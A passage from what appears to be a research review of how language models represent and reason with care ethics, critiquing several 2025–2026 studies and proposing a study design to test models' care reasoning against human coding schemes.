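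The studies of models' internal activity use the narrower sense of care. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* derived its care direction from an expanded version of the vignettes Kirgis used. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for a foundation called "care/harm" in three small models. In one of that study's dilemmas, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Care here means relieving pain, and the nurse would have the same reason to help any patient.

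Even in this narrower sense, it is unclear exactly what the Care scores measure. Models that rated care violations severely also tended to rate violations of sanctity and authority severely, while the link with fairness was weak. This surprised Kirgis, because the theory groups care with fairness. Kirgis suggested this might be because companies train all their models to avoid toxic output. If so, a high Care score may partly reflect a general aversion to anything offensive or degrading.

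But that explanation is probably incomplete. Reblitz-Richardson found that care was most consistently paired with sanctity in models without such training, and attributed the pattern to the text the models had learned from. The two studies measured different things, though, and Reblitz-Richardson used only 32 pairs of training sentences for each foundation.

Models' ratings fell furthest below people's on loyalty, but this does not show that models neglect relationships. The theory defines loyalty as allegiance to a group, not as ties to particular people. In Kirgis's sample item, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Disapproving of him has little to do with knowing what a friend needs. The high Care ratings likewise do not show that models understand relationships.

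Care reasoning still requires sensitivity to suffering, because people who don't notice distress can't respond to it. The results on Care therefore show that models have one of the things care reasoning requires. These results don't show whether models can decide between two people who both need help, or tell when help would be unwelcome.

Farid and colleagues also tested whether care explains what models choose. They used 194 dilemmas in each of six languages, written and judged by speakers of those languages. The people who judged the dilemmas had also filled in a questionnaire about their values. How strongly they valued care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language. With so few dilemmas, the test could have missed a modest link, but the result is a reason not to assume that a high questionnaire score carries over to decisions.

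### Care ethics in models' reasoning and training

A few studies have examined care ethics by name. In a paper revised in September 2026, Farid and colleagues had one model, Qwen3.5-27B, explain its judgments on eight sets of moral cases in six languages. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then estimated how much each explanation drew on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five of the six languages, between 0.38 and 0.56, while Hindi leaned more towards deontology. Care ethics was consistently a secondary theme.

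The instructions partly explain why utilitarianism came out ahead. For the ETHICS cases, the researchers often told the model which framework to use. In the Hindi instructions for the utilitarianism section, for example, they told it to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics and choose whatever produced the most overall well-being. The frameworks they list for these instructions do not include care ethics, so the fact that it appeared at all is more interesting than utilitarianism's lead. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need explanations from a model that had not been told how to reason.

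Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to reason using one of four systems of values and one of eight ethical theories, including care ethics. They tested all 32 combinations on two models and four datasets of moral cases, and measured how often the models gave the answer that the datasets counted as correct. The best combination, care ethics with the ten universal values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, averaged 62.73 percent, just ahead of deontology with Moral Foundations Theory at 62.33 percent.

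This is weak evidence for care ethics. The scores for each of these combinations varied by 6 or 7 points across models and datasets, so a lead of 0.4 points could easily be chance, especially for the best of 32. The researchers then tried the winning prompt on all 12 of their models and compared it with simpler ones:

| Prompt | Gain over asking for the answer alone |
|---|---|
| Explain your reasoning, then answer | 3.6 points |
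| Reason with Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7 points |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 points |

Asking a model to reason about care and Schwartz's values worked about as well as simply asking it to reason. Chakraborty and colleagues never tested care ethics without a system of values, so their results don't show how much it contributed. The measure was also poorly suited to detecting care reasoning. One of the four datasets was the deontology section of ETHICS, where the correct answer depends on whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, so a model could give a much more caring answer without scoring higher.

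In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) criticize most methods for improving models' moral reasoning for not engaging with theories such as deontology or care ethics. In their method, a model chooses from 37 considerations and then reasons with the ones it chose. In Spanish, the most helpful consideration was "relation-based authority", which raised accuracy (F1 score) by 11.8 points in cases where the model chose it. In English, the most helpful ones concerned moral uncertainty and first principles.

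Lee and colleagues link the Spanish result to the importance of family in Latin American culture. That may be right, but the largest of 37 gains in a language is likely to be partly luck. The correct answers in their cases also depended on the values of a character described in the prompt, so the result shows that thinking about relationships sometimes helped a small model follow someone else's priorities. That is useful, but it is only part of care.

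Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, tried to edit moral judgments directly in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They used GPT-4 to write 300 specific actions for each of four ethical theories, including care ethics, and to give each action a usual judgment and an unusual one. In one example, making a list of special dates normally shows "thoughtfulness", and the edit was meant to make the model call it "redundancy". They then tested whether the new judgment held when they reworded the action.

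| Theory | LoRA | SERAC | IKE | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care ethics | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Deontology | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

A score of 1 would mean that the new judgment always carried over. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, worked best overall. Edits about care carried over least well with LoRA and with two of the editing methods: SERAC, which consults a second model, and IKE, which puts examples in the prompt. With the other two methods, edits carried over poorly for every theory.

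GPT-4 also wrote the rewordings, and it may have changed the original more when the action was something like making a list of dates. The result therefore doesn't establish that judgments about care depend more on the details of a situation, as Gilligan thought. Ripa and Davies were testing whether an edit would last, and a model can attach the word "thoughtfulness" to a list of dates without taking into account what the person receiving a card would want.

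### A study that would settle the matter

None of the model studies described so far used Skoe's Ethic of Care Interview or Lyons's coding, or compared a model's answers as a man with its answers as a woman. One study could do all three without a new theory of care.

A test of care reasoning in models would need new dilemmas, because Skoe's stories about Lisa, Betty and Kristine may be in the training data. People also show care reasoning most clearly when they describe their own conflicts, and a model has none to describe. Wark's second study suggests a substitute, which is to give every model the same written accounts of personal conflicts. Half could involve people close to the speaker and half strangers or institutions. Some should have several versions that differ only in the relationship, so that the person asking for money is a stranger, a colleague or a sister.

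Models and people would answer in their own words, at similar length, and then respond to the same follow-up questions. Trained raters who did not know which answers came from models would score every answer for Kohlberg's stages, Lyons's codes and Skoe's levels. A model judge could do some of the scoring once its scores agreed with the raters' on individual answers.

Kohlbergian tests miss little in practice if models that reach stage 5 also reach level 3 on Skoe's scale and the two scores are correlated. They miss something important if models at the same stage differ widely in their level of care, or if most of them stay at level 2 and tell everyone to put others first. Comparing the models' scores with those of people who answered the same dilemmas would show whether any gap is specific to models.

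High care scores would raise the same doubt as high stage scores, since a model can learn to sound caring. One check would be to vary what the other person wants and see whether the advice changes. Suppose a widowed mother asks to move in with her daughter. In one version she is lonely, and in another she is proud of managing alone and has asked only because her son pressed her to. Someone who responds to the mother "in her own terms", to adapt Lyons's phrase, will give different advice in the two cases. A model that recommends an honest conversation and healthy boundaries in both has probably only learned to sound caring.

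The study should also test whether models notice a need that nobody points out, which cannot be measured by a test that states the dilemma outright. For example, a user might ask for help with a work schedule and mention in passing that their father came home from hospital on Tuesday.

To compare personas, the researchers would give each model the same dilemmas twice, telling it to answer once as a man and once as a woman. They would need about 100 dilemmas to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Jaffee and Hyde found in people (0.28 of a standard deviation), assuming the paired answers correlate at 0.5. Running ten dilemmas ten times each would not be enough, because repeated answers to the same dilemma are too similar.

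A gap between the personas would show how the model portrays men's and women's speech, not how they actually talk. If the gap were much larger than 0.28, the model would be exaggerating a difference that is small in people, and it might give users different advice on the same question depending on whether they asked as a mother or a father.
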